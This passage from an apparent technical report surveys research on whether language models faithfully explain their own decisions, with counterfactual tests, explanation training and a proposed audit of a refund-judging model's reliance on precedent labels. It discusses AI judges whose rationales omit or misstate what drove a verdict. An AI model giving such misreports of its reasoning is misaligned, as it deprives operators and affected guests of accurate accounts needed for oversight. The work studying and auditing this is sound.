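They call the original model *M*₀ and run it on each question twice, once with a cue such as "Hint: A" and once without it. The answers make up its behavior, *B*(*M*₀). A program turns each pair of answers into a correct explanation, and these explanations make up *E*(*M*₀). For example, if the model answered A with the hint and B without it, the explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B.

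They then train the model on these explanations while penalizing changes to its ordinary answers, a technique called regularization. The resulting model, *M*reg, still drifts somewhat in its answers, so they run it with and without the cues to build a new set of correct explanations, *E*(*M*reg). For example, if *M*reg now answers B even with the hint, the correct report is "would not change," although the model was trained to say "would change."

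The last step compares the trained model's reports with both sets of explanations. The Orig score measures agreement with the old set, and the Self score measures agreement with the new one. Guo and colleagues call it introspective coupling when Self is higher than Orig.

Where the old and new explanations disagreed, Qwen3-8B's reports matched its current behavior most of the time on all three tasks: 79% for exam hints, 82% for Reddit disputes and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without explanation training, its reports matched its own behavior only 14% to 18% of the time.

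To check whether the new behavior was simply easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new explanations. The copy predicted *M*reg's behavior correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for *M*reg itself. This gap is better evidence of self-knowledge than a high score alone, because the copy had learned from *M*reg's data and still did worse.

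The result depends on how the model is trained. Without the penalty, the reports matched the old behavior better than the new. In another experiment on exam hints, coupling appeared only when the training explanations agreed with the model's current behavior at least 70% of the time. But it also appeared when all the explanations came from a Llama model that initially agreed with Qwen on only 53% of them, so the agreement rate can't fully explain the coupling.

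Each model also trained on only one kind of cue, and the method needs cases where removing the cue changes the answer as well as cases where it doesn't. If removing it almost never changes the answer, the model learns to report "would not change" every time. That could easily happen with precedents in a model like Claude Opus 5.5, whose average label effect was close to zero.

### Asking a model to reverse its own answer

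A model can also propose the change itself, as in the résumé test by Madsen and colleagues. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model was asked for the smallest edit that would reverse its answer. The models judged whether movie reviews were positive and, in a second task called e-SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often the edit reversed the answer, averaged over three ways of prompting.

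| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion parameters) | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Movie reviews | Qwen 2.5 (1.5 to 72 billion) | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| e-SNLI | Llama 3 | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| e-SNLI | Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% | 93.6% |

Each doubling in model size came with a gain of about 12 percentage points. But this is weak evidence that larger models have more information about themselves, because changing "dull" to "engaging" would reverse almost any competent classifier's answer, and the study didn't test whether the edits also worked on other models.

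Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words people had marked as important. But prompting can increase this overlap without making the edits more faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to list the decisive words first, the overlap usually rose, but the edits didn't consistently reverse the answer more often. Edits reversed the answer most often when the model simply made them in the same conversation as its original classification.

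Like the résumé test, this one would miss the influence of precedents, because the model edits only the target.

### Explanations added to few-shot examples

A case library can store a rationale with each precedent, and an operator might include these rationales in the prompt. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations from different sources affect accuracy. They gave GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model six examples per prompt. The table shows average accuracy with randomly selected examples.

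| Task | No explanations | Model's own | From GPT-4o-mini | From o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 79.1% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| Sentence inference (e-SNLI) | 72.4% | 71.1% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| Sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Causal judgment | 61.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 72.4% | 69.0% | 76.8% | 76.5% |

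Models' own explanations lowered accuracy on four of the six tasks. With human explanations, which were available for the first two tasks, accuracy was 77.3% and 72.6%. Selecting the model's most faithful explanations instead of random ones raised average accuracy by only about one point, while selecting the least faithful lowered it by about four points.

However, these "faithful" explanations didn't report the models' decisions. The examples were all questions the model had initially answered wrongly, and its explanations argued for the correct answer instead. The two measures of faithfulness also disagreed about half the time. One labeled only the top quarter of explanations faithful, so the two would have disagreed just as often if the other had labeled half of them faithful at random. An operator can use such explanations to improve accuracy, but they aren't evidence of what caused a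 verdict.

### A test for judges with precedents

Nobody has trained or tested a judge on predictions about its precedents, but the method would be simple to apply. After the refund judge gave its verdict and rationale, the operator would ask, "Would your verdict change if these three labels were reversed?" The operator would then record the answer, reverse the labels in a fresh session and score the prediction. Running 100 requests 30 times with the original labels and 30 times with the reversed labels would take 6,000 runs. The operator could use the same cutoffs as Karvonen and colleagues to decide whether a verdict had changed.

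Suppose reversing the labels changes the verdict for 10 of 100 requests. The table compares a hypothetical judge with two judges that ignore the question.

| Predictor | "Yes" when the verdict changes (10 requests) | "Yes" when it doesn't (90 requests) | Correct predictions | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 8 | 12 | 86 | 0.83 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 10 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

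The judge finds eight of the ten label-dependent verdicts but gets fewer predictions right than one that always answers "no." Hase and Potts avoid this problem by using the G-mean, which multiplies the share of changes that the predictor catches by the share of unchanged answers it gets right, and takes the square root. For the judge this is

√(8/10 × 78/90) = 0.83.

Any predictor that gives the same answer every time scores zero.

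Testing on equal numbers of changed and unchanged verdicts also solves the problem, but it can make a "yes" look more reliable than it is. At the same error rates, 86% of the judge's "yes" answers would be correct on a balanced test, compared with only 40% (8 of 20) in the table, because most verdicts there don't depend on the labels. An operator should therefore check a "yes" by running the reversal before treating it as a finding.

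The operator should also ask about both changes that would alter the decision and changes that would not. When V4.1 Flash approved the hot-water refund with weak precedents, the correct answer is "yes" for reversing the APPROVE labels and "no" for hiding them. A model that answers "yes" to every question about labels would get the second one wrong. Questions about precedents written for other requests would also help, because the labels on those precedents had little effect.

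If the judge cites only criterion 3 and then correctly answers "yes" when asked whether the labels mattered, its original rationale was still a misreport, although the guest can now learn what it omitted. A wrong "no" is worse than omitting the precedents from the rationale, because a one-sentence rationale may leave them out for lack of space, but the follow-up question asks about them directly. A wrong "no" would be especially revealing if the judge had been told to ignore past decisions, because "no" would then suggest that it had obeyed.

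### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

A judge could pass this test without any special knowledge of itself. Labels affected V4.1 Flash much more when the precedents closely resembled the request, so "say yes if the cases look alike" might predict many of its verdicts, and anyone could apply that rule by reading the prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a report shows introspection only if it depends on internal states that the input doesn't reveal, a condition called privileged access. They reexamined an experiment in which Llama models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well.

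The usual test for privileged access is to train two models on the same data about one of them, then check whether that model predicts itself better than the other does. Karvonen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using about 24,000 claims per model, and found no advantage for either model in predicting itself. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that models had an advantage in explaining themselves, including when they predicted the effect of removing a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that models need more data before it appears on a wider range of behavior.

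Other evidence is also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations helped predict the behavior of every model it tested, and that models benefited from self-knowledge. Those models explained classifications of structured data, a task closer to judging refund requests than CHIVE's open-ended conversations are. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), by contrast, argues that what models say about themselves is generic. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

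The refund experiments suggest another way to test this. With the same-rule precedents, V4.1 Flash strongly followed the labels, while GPT-6.1 Sol moved slightly away from them. An operator could ask each model to predict its own verdicts on the same requests. If both relied only on general knowledge of how models behave, their predictions should be similar, and many would be wrong for at least one model. The operator should also have each model predict the other's verdicts, because a model with self-knowledge should predict its own verdicts more accurately.

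When an auditor can rerun the judge, the source of a correct prediction matters little, because predictions only help choose which verdicts to test, and an outside model may do that just as well. The source matters more when nobody can run the reversal, for example because the operator has retired the model or no edit isolates the suspected influence. Past accuracy is then the main reason to trust a prediction, and predictions based on general knowledge are likely to fail when a judge behaves unusually.

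The source of a report also matters when the judge changes. If an update makes the judge depend more on labels, an outside model that learned from the old version will keep predicting the old behavior. Guo and colleagues combined explanation training with other training that changed a model's answers, and the model's own reports followed the new behavior without new explanations to learn from. An operator relying on this would still need to rerun some label reversals after each update, because the evidence comes from hints and descriptions of users, not from precedents.
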